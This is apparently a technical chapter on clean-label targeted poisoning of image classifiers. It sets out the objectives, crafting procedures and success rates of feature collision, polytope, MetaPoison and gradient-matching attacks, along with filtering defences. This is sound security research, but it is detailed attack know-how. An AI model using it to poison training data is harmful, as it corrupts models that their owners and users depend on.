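The target gets the attacker's label if it is closer to the poison in feature space than the poison is to the boundary with any other class. In the widest-margin example, the poison is 0.5 from the threshold, so any target with a feature below 6.5 would have gotten the attacker's label.

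### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, attacked a classifier built on a fixed feature extractor. They calculated how a slight change to one training image would alter the loss on the target, then changed the image in the direction that raised that loss most. Their method did not look for feature collisions.

The calculation uses the influence function introduced earlier. Giving a training example $z = (x, y)$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ shifts the head by about $-\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z;\theta_c)$. The gradient of the training loss $R$ is zero at the clean head $\theta_c$, so $\nabla R(\theta) \approx H(\theta - \theta_c)$ nearby. The new minimum satisfies $\nabla R(\theta) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(z;\theta) = 0$, and solving for $\theta - \theta_c$ gives the formula.

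Changing the picture from $x$ to $x + \delta$ amounts to taking the weight $1/n$ away from the old example and giving it to the new one. The shift is then the difference of two such terms, and for a small $\delta$ this becomes

$$\theta_p - \theta_c \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1} \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x, y; \theta_c)\big]\, \delta.$$

The attacker cares about the target, so the last step multiplies this shift by the gradient of the target's loss under its true label $y_t$:

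$$\text{change in target loss} \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_t, y_t; \theta_c)^{\top} H^{-1} \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x, y; \theta_c)\big]\, \delta.$$

The expression in front of $\delta$ is a list with one number per pixel. Each number measures how the target's loss would change if that pixel of the training picture became slightly brighter. Koh and Liang moved each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cut back any change that exceeded their limit, retrained the head, and repeated this 100 times.

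Computing the derivative with respect to the pixels requires backpropagating through the whole extractor, even though the victim never updates it. But $\theta$ contains only the head's weights, so the training loss is convex and the approximation is well justified.

Koh and Liang used Inception v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, as the extractor and trained the head to separate dogs from fish. The pictures also came from ImageNet, so the extractor was already well suited to them. After training on 900 pictures of each class, the head classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. Koh and Liang then attacked each of those 591 separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training pictures made the head misclassify the targeted test picture in 335 cases, or 57%. Altering two worked in 77% of cases, and altering ten worked in all but one.

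The clean head classified every target in that count correctly, so these figures already measure the difference between the clean and poisoned models. The limit on the changes is less realistic. Koh and Liang required an altered picture to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. If that requirement is taken literally, saving the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit image file would erase the attack.

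Such a small change to the pixels can matter because it produces a much larger change in Inception's features. The altered pictures moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training picture and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in Inception's features. The factor of 100 in the two-pixel example is therefore plausible.

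Some training pictures also made better poisons than others. For a two-class head, the influence of a training picture on the target is proportional to

$$(1 - q)\; f(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1} f(x),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the head gives to the training picture's correct label. A picture that the head finds easy has little influence, because $1 - q$ is close to zero. Koh and Liang's most vulnerable picture showed both a dog and a fish, and the head gave its label a probability of only 77%, when the next lowest was 90%. By altering that single picture, they flipped 16 of 30 test photographs of the first author's dog, taken in various poses and places.

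The factor $H^{-1}$ is large in directions where the training features vary little, because few examples constrain the classifier's weights there. The successful changes to the pictures pushed them in such directions. Koh and Liang therefore expected the attack to get harder as the training set grows.

### One poison, 1,099 targets

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, aimed for the collision directly. Starting from a base example $b$, they looked for the picture

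$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\, \|x - b\|^2.$$

The first term is the squared distance to the target in feature space, and making it small produces the collision. The second is the squared distance to the base example in pixel space, and keeping it small keeps the label plausible. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If $\beta$ is too high, the poison never reaches the target's features, and if it is too low, the poison no longer looks like its base. The search alternates between a gradient step that brings the features closer to the target's and a step that moves the pixels part of the way back to the base.

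This formula doesn't use the clean training data. Koh and Liang needed that data to compute $H$ and to retrain the head after each step. Shafahi and colleagues needed only the extractor, the target and one base example, which an attacker could realistically have if the victim uses a public ImageNet network.

The experiment used the same Inception network and dog-and-fish task, again with 900 training pictures per class. Removing duplicates of training pictures left 1,099 test pictures, 698 of dogs and 401 of fish. Each test picture was the target in one trial, in which one poison was added to the 1,800 clean examples and a new head was trained from random weights. The head gave the target the attacker's label in all 1,099 trials, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Test accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and by 0.4% at worst.

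The 100% success rate very slightly overstates the effect of poisoning. A clean head with 99.5% accuracy already gets five or six of the 1,099 pictures wrong, and with two classes a wrong label is always the one the attacker wants. This difference is small compared with the gap between 100% and Koh and Liang's 57%. Shafahi and colleagues also reached 100% when they let no pixel change by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, which they took to be Koh and Liang's limit, so larger pixel changes alone don't explain the gap.

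The collisions were approximate. The search stopped once the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space, or after 1,000 steps. The smallest distance between any two training pictures was 3 units, so a poison that met this threshold was closer to the target than any two clean examples were to each other.

A poison that close to the target rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees, measured between the weight vectors of the clean and poisoned heads. Most of the rotation happened in the first pass through the data. The poison was just one of 1,801 training examples, and despite the large rotation, only about two of the 1,099 test pictures were classified differently.

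Shafahi and colleagues explain their success by counting. The head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit. The 1,800 clean feature vectors can span at most 1,800 of the 2,048 dimensions, which leaves at least 248 directions in which no clean training picture has any component. Let $r$ be the part of the poison's feature vector that lies in those directions, and change the clean weights $w_c$ to $w_c + a r$. For every clean training picture $x_i$ and for the poison,

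$$(w_c + a r)\cdot f(x_i) = w_c \cdot f(x_i), \qquad (w_c + a r)\cdot f(p) = w_c\cdot f(p) + a\|r\|^2.$$

The clean scores don't change, while the poison's score can take any value, given a suitable $a$. So the head can always fit the poison, and the score of a target with nearly the same features changes by nearly the same amount. The scores of other test pictures change only to the extent that their features have a component along $r$. Real training may not change the head in exactly this way, but the construction shows that the head can fit the poison without fitting the clean examples any worse.

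*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for backdoors, where the attacker also alters the test input. If a single poisoned example points in a direction that the clean data don't use, a linear model trained with it makes the same predictions on clean data as one trained without it.

Some of the 23 degrees may be due to chance. Gradient descent without a penalty never changes the weights in unused directions, so they keep their random initial values. Two heads trained on clean data from different random weights would therefore also differ by some angle.

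The counting argument implies, and Shafahi and colleagues state, that 100% success is not generally possible when the victim trains a head on fixed features. Once the examples outnumber the weights, there may be no unused direction left. The head may then have to misclassify some clean pictures to fit the poison, or leave the poison misclassified. A collision guarantees only that the target gets the same label as the poison, so the attack fails if the poison is misclassified. The attack also can't work on a target that is already in the training set with its correct label, because no head can give two labels to one feature vector.

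Having more weights than examples is sufficient for the attack but not necessary. Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cats to the training set and again succeeded on all 100 targets they tried. They argue that the 2,048 × 3 weights still outnumber the 2,700 examples, but that overcounts the weights available to fit them. Only the differences between the classes' weights affect the label, which leaves 2 × 2,048 = 4,096 free parameters. The correct class must outscore two others on each of the 2,701 examples, which makes 5,402 conditions, so a perfect fit was not guaranteed. The head still fitted every training picture, presumably because cats, dogs and fish are easy to separate in Inception's features.

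Feature collision did much worse in a less favourable case. Xu and colleagues trained a ten-class head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures with a frozen ResNet-18, which has only 512 features. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 1.2% of the hard targets and 28.4% of the easy ones. The ratio of weights to examples probably explains only part of this, because small pictures also leave the attacker much less room to produce a collision without visible changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values to match 512 features, about six per feature, whereas Inception's standard input has about 130 per feature.

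### Surrounding the target

A poison picture that matches the target in one extractor's features usually doesn't match it in another's. An attacker who doesn't have the victim's extractor can train substitutes and make the poison match the target in all of them, but this imposes hundreds or thousands of conditions on each picture. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) found in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that traces of the target then become visible in the poisons, and in one case almost a whole fish appeared in a picture of a hook.

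Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, uses several poisons $p_1, \dots, p_k$ from the same class and places them around the target. It requires the target's features to be a weighted average of the poisons' features:

$$f(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i f(p_i), \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i = 1.$$

The set of all such averages is the **convex hull** of the poisons: a line segment for two, a triangle for three. If a linear head gives every poison the label $y_a$, then the lead $g_j$ is positive at every poison. Because $g_j$ is linear apart from a constant and the coefficients sum to one,

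$$g_j(f(x_t)) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, g_j(f(p_i)) > 0,$$

so the target gets $y_a$ too. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse. If the target lies outside the hull, some flat boundary separates it from all the poisons, and a head with that boundary would fit the poisons and still classify the target correctly. With $k = 1$ the condition reduces to a collision. For $k > 1$ the head has to be linear, since a curved boundary could pass around the target.

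Poisons can be close to the target without causing the classifier to mislabel it. Zhu and colleagues draw a two-dimensional example in which two poisons are the closest training points to the target, both on the same side of it, and the widest-margin classifier still labels the target correctly. When the poisons are further apart but the segment between them passes close to the target, the classifier mislabels it.

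The attacker hopes that this arrangement, built on the substitutes, will roughly hold in the victim's extractor too. Suppose the attack works whenever the target is within distance $\rho$ of a point that the head assigns to $y_a$. A colliding poison then covers a ball of radius $\rho$ around itself. A set of poisons covers a larger region, everything within $\rho$ of its hull, so the attack can succeed despite larger errors in the attacker's guess about $f$.

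"Surround" is a loose description, though, because the hull of five points has at most four dimensions and ResNet-18's feature space has 512. Almost any shift will push the target out of the hull. The strict guarantee then no longer holds, and the attack relies on the margin $\rho$.

Each victim network had a feature extractor trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and a classification head trained on 500 others from the same ten classes. The attacker altered five ship images so that the victims would classify a chosen frog image as a ship. The attacker crafted these poisons using 18 substitute networks of six architectures, and the eight victims included two architectures that were not among the six. With five poisons, the feature collision attack did not exceed 50% success against any victim, while the convex polytope attack approached or exceeded 50% against most of them.

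Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the convex polytope objective stops rewarding improvement once the target is inside the hull. The target therefore tends to end up just inside the edge, where a small error will push it out again. They fixed all the coefficients at $1/k$, which puts the target at the centre:

$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_k} \left\| f(x_t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(p_i) \right\|^2.$$

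In practice they added up this quantity over all the substitutes, scaled by the size of the target's features in each.

This looks like feature collision with several poisons, and Zhu and colleagues describe feature collision as the case of equal coefficients. But the two objectives differ. Writing $\bar f$ for the average of the poisons' features,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|f(p_i) - f(x_t)\|^2 = \|\bar f - f(x_t)\|^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|f(p_i) - \bar f\|^2.$$

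Feature collision minimizes the left-hand side, which also forces the poisons together, while bullseye polytope minimizes only the first term on the right and does not limit how far apart the poisons are.

Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the ship and frog experiment. A version of their attack that averages over three random variations of each substitute succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than the convex polytope attack. The basic version took 47 minutes per target, compared with 1,002 for convex polytope, because it doesn't search for coefficients. They also tried nine sets of unequal fixed coefficients. The more even sets generally did better, especially against unfamiliar designs, so the gain seems to come from centring the target and not just from fixing the coefficients.

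The attacker can also target an object instead of a single picture. Aghakhani and colleagues replaced $f(x_t)$ with the average features of five views of the same car and still used five poisons. The attack worked on about half of the views that the attacker hadn't used, 16 percentage points more than with a single view.

### Why surrounding sometimes fails

With five poisons and a shorter search, bullseye polytope succeeded on 42.5% of attempts, averaged over the eight victims. Using more poisons raised the success rate, from 28% with three to 57.75% with ten, but allowing larger pixel changes barely helped beyond a certain point. Aghakhani and colleagues traced most failures to clean training pictures of the target's class that were close to the target in the victim's feature space, which kept the region around the target assigned to the correct class. The head also often misclassified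 a few of the poisons, giving only 84% of them the intended label.

So the collision argument's condition that the head must fit the poison matters in practice as well as in the worked example. Counting weights wouldn't have predicted these failures. Even ResNet-18, one of the victims, has more features than there were training pictures (500), so its head could have fitted all of them, but training didn't find such a fit.

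The victim can also find poisons by their position among the features. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of how to audit training labels, points out that a frozen encoder isn't trained on the dataset's labels. Poison therefore can't distort the features of the clean pictures, and a poison labelled "ship" that sits among frogs stands out. Aghakhani and colleagues tested a filter that removes any training picture whose label differs from the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours. With five poisons and $k = 10$, the filter reduced the success rate from 42.5% to zero, but it also removed about 21 clean pictures out of 500. With ten poisons and the same $k$, 26.5% of attacks still succeeded because the poisons were one another's neighbours, and the victim needed $k = 22$ to stop nearly all of them. The filter was much weaker when the target belonged to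 none of the victim's classes. For pictures of flowers, attacks with 25 poisons still succeeded 66% of the time at $k = 50$, since no cluster of correctly labelled flowers surrounded the poisons.

Attacks succeed less often when the attacker knows less about the extractor. In all the figures so far, the substitutes had learned from the same pictures as the victim's extractor. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes on entirely different CIFAR-10 pictures, the success rates of both polytope attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring the target brought almost no advantage. A victim with a privately trained extractor is therefore harder to attack than one who uses a public ImageNet network.

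Surrounding the target helps even when the attacker has the victim's exact extractor, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Feature collision almost always failed on the hard targets, but bullseye polytope succeeded on about half of them, probably because it has fewer conditions to meet. In feature collision, each of the 25 poisons must match all 512 of the target's features by itself, with a tight limit on how much its pixels can change. In bullseye polytope, only the poisons' average must match, so each poison can make up for what the others miss.

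## Poisoning a network that learns its features from the poisoned data

A collision can disappear if the victim also trains the extractor. In the two-pixel example, the poison $(0.06, 0)$ and the target $(0.06, 1)$ both had feature 6 because the extractor $f(x) = 100\,x_1$ didn't use the second pixel.

Suppose the second pixel is 0 in every base-class picture and 1 in every target-class picture, and training can now set a weight $c$ on it:

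$$f(x) = 100\,x_1 + c\,x_2.$$

At $c = 0$, the poison's feature is only 1 below that of the nearest target-class picture, but raising $c$ widens the gap. At $c = 10$, the target-class pictures have features 17, 18 and 19, while the base-class pictures stay at 1, 2 and 3 and the poison at 6. The widest-margin threshold is then $(6+17)/2 = 11.5$. All seven training pictures are on the correct side of it, and so is the target, whose feature has risen to 16. Setting $c = 0$ with a threshold of 6.5 also fits the seven training pictures, but gradient descent keeps lowering the loss after every label is right, and a wider gap lowers it.

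The same thing can be seen in the gradients. Let $q(x)$ be the list of class probabilities for a picture, $e_a$ the list with a 1 for the attacker's class and 0 elsewhere, and $J(x)$ the derivative of the features with respect to the extractor's weights $\phi$. For a picture labelled $y_a$ and a linear head $W$,

$$\nabla_W \ell = (q(x) - e_a)\, f(x)^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_\phi \ell = J(x)^{\top} W^{\top} (q(x) - e_a).$$

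If the poison and the target have equal features, the first expression is the same for both. Training the head on the poison then has the same effect as training it on a mislabelled copy of the target, and with fixed features this stays true at every step. The second expression also depends on $J$, which can differ between two pictures with the same features. In the example, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $c$ is $x_2$, which is 1 for the target and 0 for the poison. A training step on a mislabelled copy of the target would therefore lower $c$, but a step on the poison leaves it unchanged.

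### Watermarked poisons

Shafahi and colleagues observed this in a small version of AlexNet, an early image network. They first trained it on clean CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, reaching a test accuracy of 74.5%. Then they added poison and trained every layer for ten more epochs, keeping the very low learning rate from the end of the first training. They call this end-to-end training, but it is fine-tuning rather than training from scratch, because the network already had features learned from clean pictures. The attacker also knew the network's weights and used them to craft the poisons.

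In one run, Shafahi and colleagues altered a picture of a frog so that it collided with a test picture of an airplane, meaning that the network gave the two almost the same features. After the extra training, the frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, the airplane's were still close to those of other airplanes, and the attack had failed. The researchers explain that the search for a collision exploits flaws in the network's early layers, and that training on the poison with its correct label, "frog", repairs them. Defenders deliberately use the same kind of training, called adversarial training, in which they train a network on altered inputs with the correct labels so that such alterations stop working.

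To keep the poison and the target together, they mixed a faint copy of the target into each base example $b$ before searching for the collision:

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, x_t + (1-\gamma)\, b, \qquad \gamma = 0.3.$$

They called the faint copy a watermark and used 50 different base examples. Adding a third pixel to the small example shows how the watermark can help. This pixel represents a detail that only the target has, so it is 1 in the target and 0 in every clean training picture. Each watermarked poison has a value of 0.3 at that pixel. Training can fit the poisons partly by lowering the pixel's weight, and no clean picture pushes the weight back up. If the weight falls far enough, the target's feature drops into the base class's range.

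With 50 poisons, 0.1% of the training set, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. That figure comes from 30 random targets, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points. The success rate rose steadily as the number of poisons went from 1 to 70, and fell when the watermark was fainter. When the targets were airplanes and the poisons were made from frog images, 53% of attacks on random targets succeeded, compared with 70% on the 50 airplanes the network had classified correctly with the least confidence. Shafahi and colleagues removed the collision search, the variety of base examples and the watermark one at a time, and found that all three were necessary.

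Training the whole network on the poisoned data turned the head's decision boundary by only a fraction of a degree. The network mislabelled the target because the target's features moved out of its own class and into the base class. When only the head was trained, on fixed features, the target's features stayed where they were and the boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees.

The watermark weakens the claim that the poisons are clean-label, because it puts a faint picture of the target into the training set 50 times under the wrong label. That is a step towards adding the mislabelled target itself. Shafahi and colleagues report that people would not notice the watermark at 30% opacity for some targets, but the frog images watermarked with airplanes looked more visibly altered than the dog images watermarked with birds.

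### Differentiating through training

Instead of using collisions, an attacker can try to solve the two-level problem directly by working out how each pixel of a poison affects the trained network. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to try this on every layer of a deep network. Earlier attacks relied on formulas that hold only at an exact minimum of the training loss and that take time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters to solve.

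Back-gradient optimization replaces the exact minimum with a fixed number of training steps and follows the effect of the poison backwards through them. Following it forwards, as described earlier, means carrying the derivative of every parameter with respect to every pixel. Backwards, it is enough to carry one number per parameter and one per pixel. Let $v$ start as the gradient of the attacker's loss at the final parameters, and let $u$, the gradient for the pixels, start at zero. For each training step $k$, from the last to the first,

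$$u \leftarrow u - \frac{\eta}{n} \left[\frac{\partial}{\partial x_p} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_p, y_p; \theta_k)\right]^{\top} v, \qquad v \leftarrow (I - \eta H_k)\, v.$$

The first update adds the poison's direct effect at step $k$, and the second carries the attacker's gradient back to the previous step. Both need the parameters $\theta_k$, and storing them for every step takes too much memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead recomputed them by running gradient descent in reverse, adding back at each step roughly what training had subtracted. They also limited training to between 60 and 200 steps.

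The method worked well on small models. Poisoning about 15% of a spam filter's training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden units to as much as 25%. In ransomware detection, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. These attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy, and they were not clean-label because the attacker chose the poisons' labels.

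Muñoz-González and colleagues poisoned a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, trained to tell the handwritten digits 1, 5 and 6 apart. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 training images raised its error slightly, but not significantly, across five splits of the data. The same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. They concluded that deep networks "seem to be more resilient", at least in this simple case and with less than 1% of the data poisoned. They added that a systematic study was still to come.

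Huang and colleagues later quoted the conclusion but left out the qualification about the very small share of poison. That qualification matters because ten images are few and overall accuracy is hard to attack. Huang and colleagues' own method, which often succeeds against single targets, raised overall error by only a few percentage points. But Engstrom and colleagues, using the exact gradients described earlier, did much more damage to a CIFAR-10 network. The 2017 result therefore shows the limits of one attack with ten poisons and is weak evidence that deep networks resist poison in general.

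### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison, the method of Huang and colleagues, also differentiates through training, but through just two steps of it. Starting from some parameters $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_1),$$

where $L$ is the training loss on the clean data and the current poisons together. The attacker then changes the poisons' pixels in the direction that most reduces $\ell(x_t, y_a; \theta_2)$, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Each update asks how the poisons could have nudged the network further towards the wrong label two steps later.

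Two steps are a tiny part of training, and the attacker doesn't know the victim's starting weights. So Huang and colleagues used 24 networks at different stages, from barely trained to trained for about 24 epochs. They averaged the attacker's loss over all 24 networks before each change to the poisons. Between changes, every network trained for one more epoch on clean data, and any that reached the final epoch restarted from new random weights.

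To lower this average, a poison has to push many networks in the same direction, both early and late in training. Exploiting a quirk of one set of weights isn't enough, because the other 23 networks don't share the quirk and the set of networks keeps changing. The victim's network starts from its own random weights, then passes through stages similar to those on which the attacker crafted the poisons. The poison's effect isn't guaranteed to carry over to the victim's network, but it can for the same reason that a classifier trained on many photographs works on new ones.

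In one test, Huang and colleagues used a loss that drops below zero when the network gives the target the attacker's label. Crafting lowered the average look-ahead loss from about 9 to about 4, so two training steps on the finished poisons were not enough to change the label. The same poisons did change it in many victim networks trained from scratch, which trained on them again in every epoch. The look-ahead loss stopped falling after about 25 rounds of crafting, but the poisons kept getting more effective for up to 200 rounds. An attacker therefore can't judge the poisons by the crafting loss and has to train test victims.

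Other tests support the design to varying degrees. A single surrogate network was useless, and adding more than about 24 brought little further benefit. Looking two to nine steps ahead worked about equally well, but looking only one step ahead gave weaker poisons. Restarting the surrogates from new random weights raised success from 51% to 60% over 100 victim runs. Chance could easily produce a nine-point difference with so few runs, although Huang and colleagues call the gain significant.

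These were the first clean-label attacks to succeed on deep networks trained from scratch. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, or 500 images, they succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. On ResNet20, a 20-layer network, 72% of attempts made it classify a bird as a dog. Success fell most when the poisoning budget was cut from 1% to 0.1%, although a single altered dog image was occasionally enough. Feature collision failed at every budget.

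The same method did far better under fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues copied the setup of Shafahi and colleagues, with every layer trained from pretrained weights that the attacker knew, and reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons and no watermark. When the network was trained from scratch, attacks with twenty times as many poisons succeeded less often. Part of the difference is that the attacker knew the initial weights in fine-tuning, so the poisons had to work from only one starting point.

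The poisons worked without a collision. In a fine-tuning run with five poisons, the poisons' features were neither near the target nor among the target's class before training, but training still moved the target into the poisons' class. A filter that looks for poisons among the target's neighbours might therefore miss them. In another experiment, the poisons made up 10% of the data and were spread over all ten CIFAR-10 classes. In 40–50% of runs, the network gave a target bird whichever wrong label the attacker had chosen. A collision can give the target only the poison's own label, so if the attack had relied on collisions, poisons from the other nine classes would not have helped.

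The attacker also doesn't need to get every poison into the training set. A random 500 out of 5,000 poisons crafted together worked better than 500 crafted by themselves. Huang and colleagues suggest that having more pixels to adjust makes it easier to find effective poisons. Poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-10 succeeded more than 15% of the time against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training procedure.

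### Matching gradients

Crafting 500 poisons this way took about six hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimated that it would take more than 500 processor-days for ImageNet, and looked for something cheaper. A one-step look-ahead suggests what to try. If the victim takes a single small step along the training gradient $g$, the attacker's loss becomes approximately

$$\ell(x_t, y_a; \theta - \alpha g) \approx \ell(x_t, y_a; \theta) - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_t, y_a; \theta) \cdot g.$$

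The step helps the attacker if $g$ points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target. So the attacker can compare the two gradients directly, without simulating any training.

Write $g_t = \nabla_\theta \ell(x_t, y_a; \theta)$ for the gradient that the target would produce if the victim trained on it with the attacker's label, and $g_p = \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ell(p_i, y_i; \theta)$ for the sum of the gradients that the poisons produce with their own labels. Gradient matching minimizes the alignment loss

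$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

The numerator, $g_t \cdot g_p$, is large when the two gradients would change the same parameters in the same directions. Dividing by the gradients' lengths leaves the cosine of the angle between them, so the loss depends only on their directions. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular, and 2 if they are opposed. If $g_t = (3, 4)$ and $g_p = (4, 3)$, the cosine is $24/25$ and the loss is 0.04. Making $g_p$ ten times as long would not change the loss.

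Matching only the direction of the gradients helps because their length varies greatly during training, so no set of poisons could match it throughout. When Geiping and colleagues also matched length on ResNet-18, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 61%. For very thin networks, however, matching both worked better.

The gradients are taken with respect to the weights of every layer. If they were taken only for the head, a collision would match them exactly, because a poison with the target's features and the attacker's label produces the same head gradient as the mislabelled target. With the earlier layers included, training on the poisons must also change the features in the way that training on the mislabelled target would.

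The attacker computes all this at the fixed parameters of one network trained on clean data. It is surprising that one network is enough, since Huang and colleagues had found single surrogates useless. Geiping and colleagues note that without a limit on pixel changes, the best poison would be a copy of the target, whose gradient matches at every setting of the parameters. A limit rules out a perfect match, but a match found at one setting may partly hold at others.

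Their tests suggest that randomly changing the poisons during crafting greatly helps the attack. At every step the attacker shifts, crops or flips each poison before computing its gradient, so the poisons can't depend on exact pixel positions. When the victim also shifted and flipped its training images, as is normal, the attacker's random changes raised success from 32.5% to 91.25%. The attacker also starts the search eight times from different random changes, takes 250 steps per search, and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest alignment loss. With only 50 steps, success was 40%. These figures are for CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images changed by at most 16 levels. Adding surrogate networks still helped, but modestly.

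Crafting involves only the poisons, the target and the trained surrogate, so the computation required doesn't grow with the size of the clean dataset. The attacker also doesn't need the victim's exact data. In ImageNet tests with five runs per setting, the attack worked in three runs when the victim trained on a random 30% of the poisoned dataset, and in all five when the victim trained on half of it.

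Geiping and colleagues also prove a proposition about why the victim's training lowers the attacker's loss. Let $\ell_t(\theta)$ be the loss on the mislabelled target and $\gamma_k$ the angle between its gradient and the gradient of the victim's whole training loss at step $k$. If the gradient of $\ell_t$ changes smoothly, with constant $M$, a step of size $\eta_k$ gives

$$\ell_t(\theta_{k+1}) \le \ell_t(\theta_k) - \eta_k \|\nabla \ell_t\|\,\|\nabla L\| \cos\gamma_k + \eta_k^2 M \|\nabla L\|^2.$$

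So the attacker's loss falls whenever

$$\eta_k M < \cos\gamma_k\, \frac{\|\nabla \ell_t\|}{\|\nabla L\|}.$$

(The last ratio is inverted in the proposition as printed; the form given here is from the proof.) According to the proposition, if the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from some step onwards, the gradient of $\ell_t$ tends to zero. This also requires that the steps not shrink too quickly, a condition missing from the proposition.

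This explains how ordinary training can help the attacker, but it doesn't prove that the attack works, because it assumes the alignment that the attacker needs. Crafting aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, but the victim's training passes through thousands of others. Crafting also aligns only the poisons' gradient, while $\gamma_k$ also depends on the clean examples, which make up 99% or more of the data. Even with alignment, a gradient of zero means only that $\ell_t$ has levelled off, possibly at a value where the target still has its correct label.

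Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment while training ResNet-18 on clean and poisoned data. It started positive in both networks and stayed positive in the poisoned one until the end of training. In the clean network it later turned negative, so further training made the wrong label less likely. The proposition's main assumption therefore held on average in that run, although nobody has shown that it must.

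For ImageNet, the attacker could download a public pretrained network as the surrogate and craft the poisons in under four processor-hours. The victim did not use that network and trained a new one from random weights. With 0.1% of the training images changed by at most 8 of 255 levels per pixel value, victim networks gave unaltered test pictures the attacker's chosen label, for example labelling an otter "Labrador retriever". At half that budget, the attack succeeded on 80% of targets with ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues used ten targets and trained one victim for each, so the true rate could be anywhere from under half to nearly 100%.

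The attack is also larger than the percentage makes it sound. The poisons all came from the attacker's class, and 0.1% of ImageNet is about 1,280 pictures, roughly as many as one class contains, so the attacker alters nearly every picture of a Labrador in the dataset. Someone who posts a few pictures online could not do this, but someone who supplies all the pictures of one rare class might.

The attack was weaker against Cloud AutoML, a system the attacker knew less about. On a version of ImageNet uploaded there, with changes of up to 32 levels, the attacker's label ranked first in one of five training runs and in the top five in all of them.

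### Later tests

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used gradient matching with 500 poisons against ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on 15 of 20 targets when pixels could change by 8 levels, on 19 at 16 levels and on all 20 at 22 levels. In the same experiments, feature collision against a pretrained extractor succeeded on three to seven targets out of 20. Fixed features are easier to attack with a method that exploits them well, such as a polytope attack, but a strong attack on learned features can succeed more often than a weak attack on fixed ones.

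Testing only at a 1% budget can obscure how strongly success depends on the number of poisons. When Xu and colleagues attacked the hardest and easiest dogs by EPA score, success at 1% was above 96% for both groups. At 0.1%, it was 26% for the hardest and 66% for the easiest. Success also depends on the architecture. On VGG-13, an older design without the shortcut connections of ResNet-18, the attack always succeeded on the easiest targets, but its success rates on the hardest were only 9% and 22% for two choices of the attacker's label.

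Collision attacks sometimes work on networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues tested the feature collision and bullseye polytope objectives in their own poison-crafting procedure, with the same random shifts and restarts. On ResNet-18, feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time and bullseye polytope 3.75%, compared with 90% for gradient matching. On a six-layer network, the rates were 52.5%, 78.75% and 86.25%, respectively. They attribute the difference to the shallower network, but they had also doubled the permitted pixel change from 16 levels to 32, so either change could be responsible.

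Xu and colleagues found something similar on TinyImageNet, with a 16-layer network trained from scratch and only 50 of 100,000 images poisoned. Across six groups of targets, bullseye polytope succeeded about 62% of the time and gradient matching about 67%. Bullseye polytope also succeeded often on images that clean networks classified consistently, so mistakes by the clean model can't explain its success. In the two-pixel example and in AlexNet, training separated the poisons from the target. Xu and colleagues believe their networks had learned too little, and if so, training may not have gone far enough to do the same here.

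Defences against gradient matching have changed more than the attack. Geiping and colleagues found in 2020 that the attack's poisons were spread among the clean pictures in the victim's feature space. An outlier filter that removed 500 pictures caught 248 poisons, compared with the 200 that random removal would have caught. Han and colleagues instead compare pictures in the feature space of a separate network, trained on other data, and assume that an expert has confirmed two poisons and 20 clean pictures. Their filter removes every picture whose features are closer to those of the confirmed poisons than to those of the confirmed clean pictures. It caught more than 480 of the 500 poisons while removing less than 2% of the training set, and gradient matching then succeeded on at most one target in 20. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to make the poisons less alike.

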